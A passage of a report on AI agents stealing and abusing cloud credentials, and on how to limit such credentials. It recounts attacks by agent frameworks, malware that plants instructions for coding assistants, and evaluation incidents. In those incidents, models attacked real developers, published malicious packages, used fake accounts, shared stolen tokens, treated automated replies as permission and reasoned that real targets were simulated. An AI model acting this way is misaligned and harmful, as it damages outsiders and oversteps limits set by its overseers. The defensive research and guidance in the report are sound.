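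The attackers used it to make about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour. Cloudflare has not confirmed whether any returned data. The attackers also created small programs on Cloudflare's network, with names beginning "artex-", and tried to keep their access. Such programs can keep running after the owner revokes the token, so the owner has to find and delete them separately.

A limit on requests would have slowed the attackers, but a single successful request might have been enough to copy a valuable database. Restricting the token to the pipeline's own addresses would have stopped them from using it elsewhere, though not from running commands inside the pipeline. The most reliable control would have been to give the token only the permissions the pipeline needed, because a token that can only update a website, for example, can't copy a database.

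The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) relays the account of Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure for other companies. Staff had put a monitoring dashboard online for testing without changing its default administrator password. On 26 October an attacker using ARTEX got in through the dashboard, and later found machine credentials that also worked in the production environment, where the company keeps its live systems. The attacker reached production on 29 October and used the credentials to access the database network. The breach exposed customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords).

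If the machine credentials had worked only in the test environment, the forgotten dashboard would probably have exposed little of value. Chainstack detected the intruder and cut off the access on 31 October. The intruder took three days to get from entry to production, much longer than the FBI's three hours, and Chainstack does not explain the delay.

McCarthy and Ramati describe a longer chain in a campaign they call ARTEX-Harvester, which they linked, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The same operator tried stolen cloud keys, public storage, sign-up pages and password resets. Almost every request came from a different address. One target saw more than 220 addresses, so blocking them one at a time would have done little.

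One of these attempts succeeded through the victim's build pipeline. The attacker used stolen credentials to enter private code repositories and create new branches. The victim's cloud gave jobs from those branches the access it would give a developer's jobs. The jobs then collected the pipeline's secrets and files describing the company's cloud setup. As in the nx case, the intruder needed no stored cloud key. A rule accepting jobs only from a protected branch would probably have blocked the attacker's jobs.

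Meanwhile, the attacker had stolen a token from an application in the victim's Kubernetes cluster. The token allowed its holder to start programs with control over the underlying machine, a permission few applications need. The attacker used it to start a program that collected the tokens of every other program on that machine. One of these belonged to a tool that manages security certificates, but it could also be used to read the secrets of the system that deploys the company's software. Those secrets gave the attacker administrator rights over the cluster. Removing either excessive permission would have blocked this route to administrator rights.

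### Google's six-hour campaign

Attackers were building similar systems before ARTEX existed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, covers the campaign in which agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026 and reports that the six hours included building and launching the system.

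According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker built the system in the victim's cloud from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents, and probably wanted money. Text files served as playbooks for scanning and harvesting. The agents sent their traffic from the victim's addresses, which made it look legitimate, and changed address without an operator's help. Strict limits on where the victim's machines could connect might have stopped the agents from attacking outsiders.

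The stolen credentials belonged to other organisations. The agents needed the first victim mainly as a base, for its ordinary computing and network connection rather than its GPUs. The attacker did not need a ready-made framework, which is another reason to expect the withdrawal of ARTEX to have little effect, although ARTEX does save an operator the work of assembling such a system.

Accounts of the campaign differ over the human's role. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* says the agents planned, built and ran it almost without human intervention, while SiliconANGLE says the attacker assembled the system. Most likely, a person broke in and set up the agents, perhaps using the chatbot to write much of the code, and the agents then did most of the scanning and harvesting. The six hours measure only how quickly they worked together, so they don't establish how much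 of the work each did.

Another system in Google's report managed more than 23,800 stolen credentials in real time, including keys for cloud and AI services, according to IT-Administrator. The system may not have stolen them itself, so this figure is not a count of credentials stolen by agents.

The criminal group TeamPCP, which Aqua considered a plausible culprit in the March attack on Trivy, has tried to use its victims' agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group has used the malware DUSTMAKER since April 2026, mainly to steal credentials from build pipelines. The malware plants instructions in folders that AI coding assistants read, to make the assistants run commands in the background. An assistant that follows these instructions is a steered agent.

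### How much the operators did

In Amazon's ARTEX cases, people chose the countries and the kinds of target, set the limits and decided which credentials were worth most. The agents did the repetitive work of searching, testing and retrying. Check Point likewise found that ARTEX needed little human input during an attack.

Stealing keys suits such agents because they can easily check the result. An agent can misread a page and wrongly identify a serious flaw, but it can test a key by sending the provider a small request. A person is still useful for deciding what to do with the keys that work. The ease of checking keys may partly explain why the self-funding campaigns could run on such a large scale.

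A large number of victims in a short time can be evidence that people spent little time on each one. The Vanguard USA cites CrowdStrike's finding that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, nearly 13 a day. A lone operator could not have closely supervised that many intrusions, though a team might have. An operator can also intervene through the console without leaving any sign the victim could recognise.

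Amazon's best evidence of an agent working alone comes from another decoy, which imitated an MCP server. Such servers give AI agents a list of tools and descriptions of how to use them. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that the intruder asked for the list and, within 348 milliseconds of reading it, correctly used a tool to take decoy cloud credentials. It tested them within ten seconds. In 12.7 minutes, it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error, including listing storage buckets and users and asking for a key to Amazon Bedrock.

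Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. It argued that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake, while a fixed script could not have used tools it had never seen. The argument about scripts is too strong, because MCP servers describe their tools in a standard format and a script could search the descriptions for words such as "credentials". A reply in 348 milliseconds would also be very fast for a large language model. About a quarter of the actions followed the previous one in under half a second, which suggests that ordinary code sent some of them in batches.

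The intruder's response to failure is more convincing. It tried five ways of getting the decoy's synthetic data out and changed its approach when they did not work. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. A model might take that long to work out a new plan, but a person could also have typed a short instruction in that time. The decoy was meant to be broken into, so the intruder's progress is weak evidence of how it would have done against a well-defended account.

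## What controlled tests of agents have found

Researchers who run a controlled test know which model they used, what access it started with and what they asked it to do. Investigators of a real intrusion usually have to infer an agent's role from the traces it left. Controlled tests can measure whether an agent can exploit credentials and computing resources, and whether it does so without being asked. Ability doesn't always predict behavior, since a very capable agent may stay within its task while a weaker one goes beyond it and fails. Many of the published results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

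### From a leaked key to stolen data

*AWS Security Digest #260* summarises experiments in which agents received a leaked AWS access key and stole data in about a minute. The agents listed the key's permissions, found credentials for another account in a storage bucket, used them to take on a more powerful role, and located and downloaded the files. Keeping credentials out of the bucket would have blocked this route to the data.

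The result mainly shows how little time an owner has to react if a working attack route exists. It doesn't show that the agents were eight times as good as the intruder in the AWS case of November 2025, who took eight minutes to get an administrator's key. The researchers had presumably prepared a route that worked, and the digest gives neither the models nor the number of attempts.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more realistic test by AISI. The target was a staging copy of the AWS platform that AISI's own researchers use, with the same defences but no real data. An agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. Nobody had planted a flaw for it to find.

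One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user get into other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers could follow the chain, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The test doesn't establish how reliably an agent would find the weakness alone, because AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, and a security researcher working with a model found the same weakness.

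AISI also asked models to just read the platform's source code. The models reported more serious flaws this way, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. An agent working in the live environment can test a suspected flaw before reporting it, but its activity is also easier to detect. One basic alerting system missed the autonomous agent entirely, while a more advanced one flagged its repeated attempts to take on credentials.

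### Simulated company networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in May 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were undefended, and the agents began with a foothold inside.

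On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with three separately managed groups of Windows machines. The company protects its administrators with a dedicated workstation, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs software that blocks malicious programs. AISI did not plant an attack route in the range. The agents started without a login and had to obtain the research group administrator's password hash, which on Windows can often be used in place of the password.

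Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds.

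The agents had several advantages that an attacker might not. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones, so they did not have to break into the outer machines first. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. No person or AI was responding to alerts, and a security team would have had 15 hours to notice the faster model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team.

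Even so, Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, because many are loosely run. Zero Energy has no cloud accounts, so it is weaker evidence about cloud credentials than the test on AISI's own platform.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. This matters less for directed agents, because an attacker can use an open-weight model and remove any safeguards it has. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

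### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says the machine was part of a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks to attack and some systems to leave alone, but did not say how the agents could use the internet.

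In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, or used real services without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

The most serious case was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent picked two unconnected developers because keywords and network names happened to match. It proposed an apparent bug fix that hid malware and used a second fake account to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

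The agents opened their own GitHub accounts for this, so they didn't need to steal a login. One Mythos 5 agent then published its account's credentials for other agents to use. Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's agent, probably one of these, had left public. The agents in OpenAI's tests had shared credentials similarly before the Hugging Face breach.

This sharing makes the 21 per cent hard to interpret. Later agents found the accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left, so the nine runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But other agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve the task without doing so.

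Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of the exercise. To find out whether this explained the attack, AISI later gave the model a summary of the run so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When asked, the model would agree that attacking would be harmful and then attack anyway. Simple confusion about the target therefore does not fully explain the attack.

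Anthropic replayed the run from one point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The agent had already failed at the intended task by that point, so the replays are useful for comparing the models but don't measure the chance of an attack from a fresh start.

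### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it for similar behaviour without involving real people. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the test had no internet connection, and AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at a security exercise. The simulation included outside software projects that the model was not supposed to attack. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

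Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope software project in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. The article doesn't give the number of runs, but the percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. Astra created fake identities, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

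The number of completed attacks reflects both willingness and skill, since a less capable model might try and fail. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities more often in general, so skill probably does not explain the whole difference.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so the test may overstate the risk from a supervised agent. But many agents work unattended, and one that receives a similar automatic reply could treat it as approval too.

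Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack more freely because nothing seems real, or behave better because it thinks someone is probably watching. The July runs at least show that a model can attempt this kind of attack on the real internet.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

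All four took place in exercises built by the testing company Irregular. The prompts told Claude to find a hidden piece of information and said that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials for its applications and infrastructure, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to the September account, it also deleted records. An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in a test by Irregular. It broke into a real website and, according to OpenAI, found and used credentials to operate it.

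Mythos 5 did the most far-reaching damage. It found that the fictional company's setup instructions for developers included installing a package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into one of the company's databases. If the scanner had held no credentials for other systems, the attack would have exposed only the scanner. hackerbot-claw had exploited the same weakness in build pipelines.

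In the remaining July case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by using credentials from an exposed debugging page. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. It partly withdrew that assessment in September. When Anthropic edited the evidence in Mythos 5's run to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on. This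 fits AISI's later finding, although the model AISI tested continued even after being told plainly that the target was real.

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic's tests found that the classifiers on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three July incidents. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

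### One model with four different rates

Several tests have examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol stays within its task. The earliest result in the table comes from AISI's July review of cheating, which Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) summarises. The last comes from OpenAI's own testing, reported in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another model |
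|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Trying an out-of-scope or forbidden action | 12.6% | Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's 122 runs | Unsanctioned action on the real internet | 3% | Mythos 5, 21% |
| AISI's simulated internet | Completed attack on outside software | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

Sol's rate ranges from 3 to 48 per cent, so no single figure measures how often it oversteps in general. The ranking of the models also changes. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, whereas AISI found Astra more likely to attack outsiders. Both could be right, because AISI's test began with a record of failure, which may have left the model few promising options within the rules. A capable model has less reason to go outside the rules on a task it can solve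 within them.

Anthropic's figures vary even more. Its July review found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent. OpenAI's preliminary hundredfold reduction suggests that instructions matter too.

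A rate from someone else's test is therefore a poor guide to how a company's own agent would behave. To find out, the company has to test the agent with the instructions, tools and kinds of task it will have in use, including some tasks it cannot complete.

### Whether an agent could obtain its own computing

An agent can outlast a shutdown by its owner only if a copy of it is running somewhere else. Running a copy takes the model's parameters, a machine powerful enough to run them, and a way to pay for it. In 2025 AISI released RepliBench, which it describes as a benchmark for detecting emerging replication abilities. That December, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The finding of no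 harmful or spontaneous behaviour has been out of date since the incidents of 2026.

Those incidents also give some indirect evidence about whether agents can obtain computing power. During the AISI runs, Sol registered accounts with six providers of internet naming and connection services and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Mythos 5 had more trouble when it needed money. To publish its PyPI package, it tried to get an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to pay for one with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, and it then found a free email provider. Renting a large GPU machine would have been harder, since cloud providers usually require a valid means of payment.

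Neither agent was trying to copy itself, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude tried to in the July incidents. But an agent with a stolen cloud credential would not have to pay for the machines to run a copy. It would need only permission to start them, a large enough quota and an available GPU machine. The AWS intruder of November 2025 tried five times to get a GPU machine and found none available.

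## Limiting what a credential can do

An agent with a stolen cloud key can rent GPUs only if the key has permission to start machines. Credential scoping means removing such permissions in advance and adding limits, such as an early expiry or a restriction to a single network. The cloud provider applies these limits to every request, so they work against directed, steered and unprompted agents alike. They also don't depend on anyone recognising an attack in time or on a model refusing to take part.

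### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

AWS refuses requests by default. In simplified form, it allows an action only if four kinds of policy all permit it:

- The identity's own policy lists what a user or role may do.
- A permissions boundary sets an upper limit for that user or role.
- The organisation's policies set an upper limit for whole accounts.
- A session policy weakens one temporary credential and leaves the role behind it unchanged.

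AWS also refuses the action if any of these policies explicitly denies it. As a formula,

allowed actions = (I ∩ B ∩ O ∩ S) − D

where I, B, O and S are the actions that the identity's policy, the boundary, the organisation and the session policy permit. The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in all four, and D is everything that any of them explicitly denies.

Only the identity's policy grants access here. The other policies can only reduce it, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains, and a boundary or session policy has no effect unless someone writes one. A role given an administrator policy and nothing else therefore has administrator access with no upper limit.

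Session policies suit agents well. Suppose a company has a role that can read 40 buckets and an agent that needs one of them. The program that starts the agent can request a credential with a session policy naming that bucket, and AWS will refuse the agent's requests for the other 39. The restriction fails if the agent can assume the role itself, because it could request another credential without the session policy.

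The formula leaves out policies attached to the resources an identity uses. A bucket, for instance, can have its own policy listing who may read it. Within one account, permission from either the bucket's policy or the identity's policy is normally enough. AWS (2025) describes a further exception for a bucket policy that grants access to a particular user or role session. A boundary or session policy that omits the bucket then doesn't block the request, though it does if the bucket's policy names the role itself. An explicit denial always overrides permission, so a company that wants to keep an agent out of a bucket should explicitly deny it access.

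AWS is stricter about roles and encryption keys. A role's trust policy, which controls who can use the role, must explicitly allow the identity, and so must the policy on a key in AWS's encryption service. The root user, which is the account owner's login, starts with full access instead of none. Requests from one account to another follow separate rules.

### A build job that publishes a website

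GitHub's guide to OIDC federation with AWS includes a short workflow that publishes a web page. The job fetches the project's code, exchanges its signed identity for a temporary AWS credential and copies the page to a storage bucket.

Suppose a small company gives this job an administrator role, because that works the first time, and lets a job from any branch use it. An engineer later replaces the role with one that can only write files to the website's bucket, and lets only jobs from the main branch take it on. A thief who steals the job's AWS credential could do the following:

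| Action | Administrator role | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the website's pages | Yes | Yes |
| Read or delete customer data | Yes | No |
| Copy stored secrets for other services | Yes | No |
| Start GPU machines or run AI models | Yes, within the account's quotas | No |
| Create a new administrator | Yes | No |

A thief with the narrow role could still do serious harm, such as putting a fake login form on the website to collect customers' passwords. But the company can undo the change by restoring the old pages, and the thief can't use the role to create a login that still works after the credential expires.

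The role could be narrower still, since GitHub's sample job copies one file and needs permission to write only that file. For a real website, the role would need to write many files, and some publishing tools also need permission to list the bucket and delete old pages. The company could keep earlier versions of every file and deny the role permission to delete them.

The job also has a GitHub token, which the sample limits to reading the code. A second setting, `id-token: write`, lets the job request its signed identity but, despite its name, doesn't let it change anything in the repository. Someone who stole this token could not alter the project's code, whereas the thief at awesome-go could have.

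### Expiry

Expiry helps most when a thief finds an old copy of a credential. A temporary credential left in a log on Monday is useless to a thief who finds it on Tuesday. By contrast, most of the leaked credentials from 2022 that GitGuardian retested still worked in 2026.

A short credential lifetime does little against a thief who acts at once. *AWS Security Digest #260* summarises experiments in which agents needed about a minute to steal data, so even a 15-minute credential would have given them plenty of time. The thief can also use those minutes to create a user or role that lasts, as the intruder did with the over-broad deployment role in the nx case. Short-lived credentials therefore need narrow permissions as well. A thief with the administrator role can create lasting access with a single request, while one with the website's narrow role has to do all the damage before the credential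 expires.

The package registry npm limited new publishing tokens to 90 days and, in December 2025, revoked old tokens that had no expiry date. The attackers who stole the nx token used it within about two days, so a 90-day limit would not have stopped them. The limit would help more with tokens that people forget on old machines.

AWS has also extended temporary credentials to services outside its cloud. A program running on AWS can now request a signed token, and AWS explains how customers can set an outside service to trust the token and decide what it permits. If the service accepts such tokens, a company would not need to store a permanent key for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found dozens of keys to other companies' services.

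### Tying a credential to a network or machine

Many credentials work for whoever presents them. A customer can reduce this risk by adding a policy condition that makes the cloud accept a credential only from certain network addresses. This stops a thief who copies a key to a computer elsewhere. The Cloudflare token that ARTEX attackers used had no such limit. An address limit does not stop an intruder who has already got into the permitted network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face by enrolling a machine. Address limits are also awkward for build pipelines that use GitHub's own runners, because the runners share a large, changing pool of addresses with other customers' jobs.

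*Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, recommends another method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key instead of a network. The program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the service that issues the token links the token to the public key. The program then signs a short proof with the private key for each request, which a thief who finds only the token in a log can't do.

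A thief who controls the machine may be able to use the private key too. If the key is in an ordinary file beside the token, the thief can copy both. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, but while malicious software remains on the machine, it might still use the chip to sign requests.

### Conditions on the repository and branch

When a GitHub job asks AWS for a credential through OIDC, it presents a signed token containing claims, which are statements about the job. The subject claim normally identifies the repository and branch. For the main branch of the `website` repository owned by a company named `example`, it traditionally reads `repo:example/website:ref:refs/heads/main`. AWS compares the subject claim with the conditions in the trust policy of the role the job is requesting.

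All GitHub customers' tokens come from the same issuer, so an AWS role that trusted GitHub without further conditions would accept a job from any GitHub repository. AWS now refuses to create or update a role that trusts GitHub unless its trust policy checks a claim that identifies the customer, according to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*. AWS doesn't apply this requirement to existing roles until somebody edits them, so an unsafe old role can remain in use.

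A trust policy can pass this check and still be too loose. One of GitHub's examples accepts jobs from any branch, and even jobs that test proposed changes, if they run in the right repository. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns about roles that accept every repository in an organisation, because any member who can write to one of them can run a workflow that takes on the role. It recommends reserving stronger roles for protected branches or tags, which outsiders and ordinary members can't change freely. This would stop a thief who uses a developer's token to create a branch and run a malicious job there, as the ARTEX-Harvester attacker did.

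When a job uses an environment, GitHub's name for a deployment target such as production, the subject claim contains the environment's name instead of the branch's, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*. A role that trusts the production environment will accept a job from any branch that can use that environment, so the owner also has to restrict the branches in GitHub's settings. The technical blogger Akaike notes that a condition covering both the environment and the branch was difficult to write using the subject claim alone.

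In February 2026 AWS began to accept some of GitHub's other claims as separate conditions, which should make such rules easier to write. It added the same support for Google, CircleCI and Oracle's cloud (AWS, 2026). Customers can use the new conditions in organisation-wide policies as well as in individual roles, so a central security team can set a limit that still applies if one project makes a mistake.

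GitHub has also changed the subject claim to guard against the reuse of abandoned names. If a company gave up its GitHub name, a stranger could register it, create a repository with the same name as the old one and obtain tokens with the same subject. A cloud role that still trusted that subject would then accept the stranger's jobs. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 include permanent ID numbers in the claim, which a stranger can't reproduce. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owner opts in, renames them or transfers them.

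None of these conditions stops malicious code that runs inside an approved job, and the TanStack attackers used such code to publish their packages. The website job might install a poisoned package while building its pages, and that package could request the AWS credential from the correct branch. The company can reduce this risk by building the pages in one job and publishing them in another. Only the publishing job would have permission to request a signed identity, and it would install no packages. The poisoned package could still alter the pages during the build, but it could not get the AWS credential directly.

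### Read-only tokens for strangers' changes

If a pipeline token is read-only, a stranger's code can't use it to change the project or start its publishing workflow, which is how the nx attacker obtained the npm token. A read-only token doesn't protect the other secrets in a `pull_request_target` job. GitHub says such a job can also access the default branch's cache, which stores files for later jobs to reuse. If malicious code can write to the cache, it may leave a poisoned file for a later job with more access.

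Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow for a `pull_request_target` job from the default branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). This closed the route through old branches that the nx attacker had used, so removing an unsafe workflow from the default branch is now enough to stop these jobs from running it.

This change affects only the workflow file, and Socket points out that a trusted workflow may still run a stranger's code. In June 2026, GitHub released a fetching step that addresses that problem. According to The Hacker News (2026), the step also refuses a stranger's code in some `workflow_run` jobs, which start after another workflow, but only if a pull request triggered that earlier workflow.

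GitHub scheduled the same protection for all older supported versions of the step on 16 July 2026. Workflows that refer to a major version, such as v4, receive it automatically, but those that refer to an exact commit don't receive it until somebody updates them. Using an exact commit protected some projects when an intruder moved trivy-action's version tags in March, but owners who do this also need a routine for installing security fixes.

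### A separate identity for each agent

Companies often let an agent use an employee's login or a key that several agents share. NIST objects that the logs then don't show who acted, and that an agent with an employee's login can usually reach everything the employee can. If each agent has its own identity, the owner can give it only the permissions its task needs and revoke them without stopping the other agents, which was impossible with OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential.

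A separate identity limits what a thief gets by stealing one agent's credential. It doesn't stop an agent from giving its credential away, as one of the Mythos 5 agents did during AISI's tests, or from using a more powerful credential that it finds. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may look for orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer, and use them to gain wider access. Restricting an agent therefore does little if the company leaves an administrator's key in a file the agent can read.

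An agent that passes a task to another agent along with its own token gives the second agent all of its access, even if the task needs less. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development for tokens that would carry the details of the original request from one agent to the next and help narrow the permissions at each step.

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked, among other things, how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST received more than 600 responses.

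On 27 October NIST published ten design principles based on this work. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for each agent to have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, and for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST adds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and the principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A planted instruction might therefore change the agent's plan but should not change its permissions.

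NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans to publish a practical guide with example systems. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies have also recommended giving every agent a distinct identity and narrow privileges.

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued separate advice on incidents during AI training and testing. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this advice neglects credentials, because its section on monitoring omits the tokens and accounts through which agents act. His criticism is fair about monitoring, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the document refers readers to a NIST report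 on protecting identity tokens.

### Brokers that sign requests for an agent

A credential broker is a program that holds the real key and adds it to an agent's requests. Brokers are simplest with ordinary API keys, because each request contains the key. The agent uses a meaningless placeholder, and the broker replaces it with the real key before the request leaves. AWS requests instead contain a signature computed from the secret, so the broker has to remove the agent's invalid signature and compute a new one with the real secret.

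NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes a broker of this kind for sandboxed agents. The owner can restrict it to particular services and requests. In one example, the agent can use the broker to run models on Bedrock but not to do anything else there. The broker can also obtain temporary credentials from AWS and renew them itself. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* works in much the same way.

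A broker stops a thief from copying the key out of the agent's files or persuading the agent to reveal it. With a broker, the thief who asked METR's agent for its model key would have received only a placeholder. They could still have asked the agent to run models through the broker, at METR's expense, until somebody closed the exposed dashboard. A broker can't distinguish requests prompted by a thief from legitimate ones, so it needs limits on spending and on which requests it permits.

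The owner also has to decide which services the agent may reach through the broker. One of NVIDIA's examples allows full access to the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. If the key behind the broker is allowed to take on a role, AWS could send a real credential back to the agent, and NVIDIA's documentation does not describe a filter to remove it. An owner who wants to keep all real credentials away from the agent should block requests for temporary ones.

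Some programs also need changes before they work with NVIDIA's broker. It rejects requests larger than 10 mebibytes if it has to sign their full contents, and it doesn't support one of the ways AWS software splits an upload into signed pieces. Developers can choose settings for large uploads, but they have to know to do so.

*AWS Security Digest #260* describes another design, in which the broker keeps short-lived credentials in memory instead of in files or environment variables. Malware that searches files wouldn't find them, but a program that obtains a usable credential from the broker could probably still copy it. Any broker is a valuable target because it may hold keys for many agents. The broker should run on a machine that the agents can't control, or an agent that escapes its limits could take the keys.

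### Harm within the permitted limits

An agent needs some permissions to be useful, and it can misuse them. An agent that removes duplicate customer records needs permission to delete records, which also lets it delete the only copy of one. Limiting the credential's scope can't solve this problem, but the owner then knows where to prepare for harm. The owner could keep backups the agent can't reach, or let the agent only mark records for another program to check and delete later.

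Several narrow permissions can also add up to a broad one, as in the five-step chain a model found on AISI's own cloud platform. Owners therefore have to read an identity's policy and also check what the identity could obtain by using its permissions in sequence.

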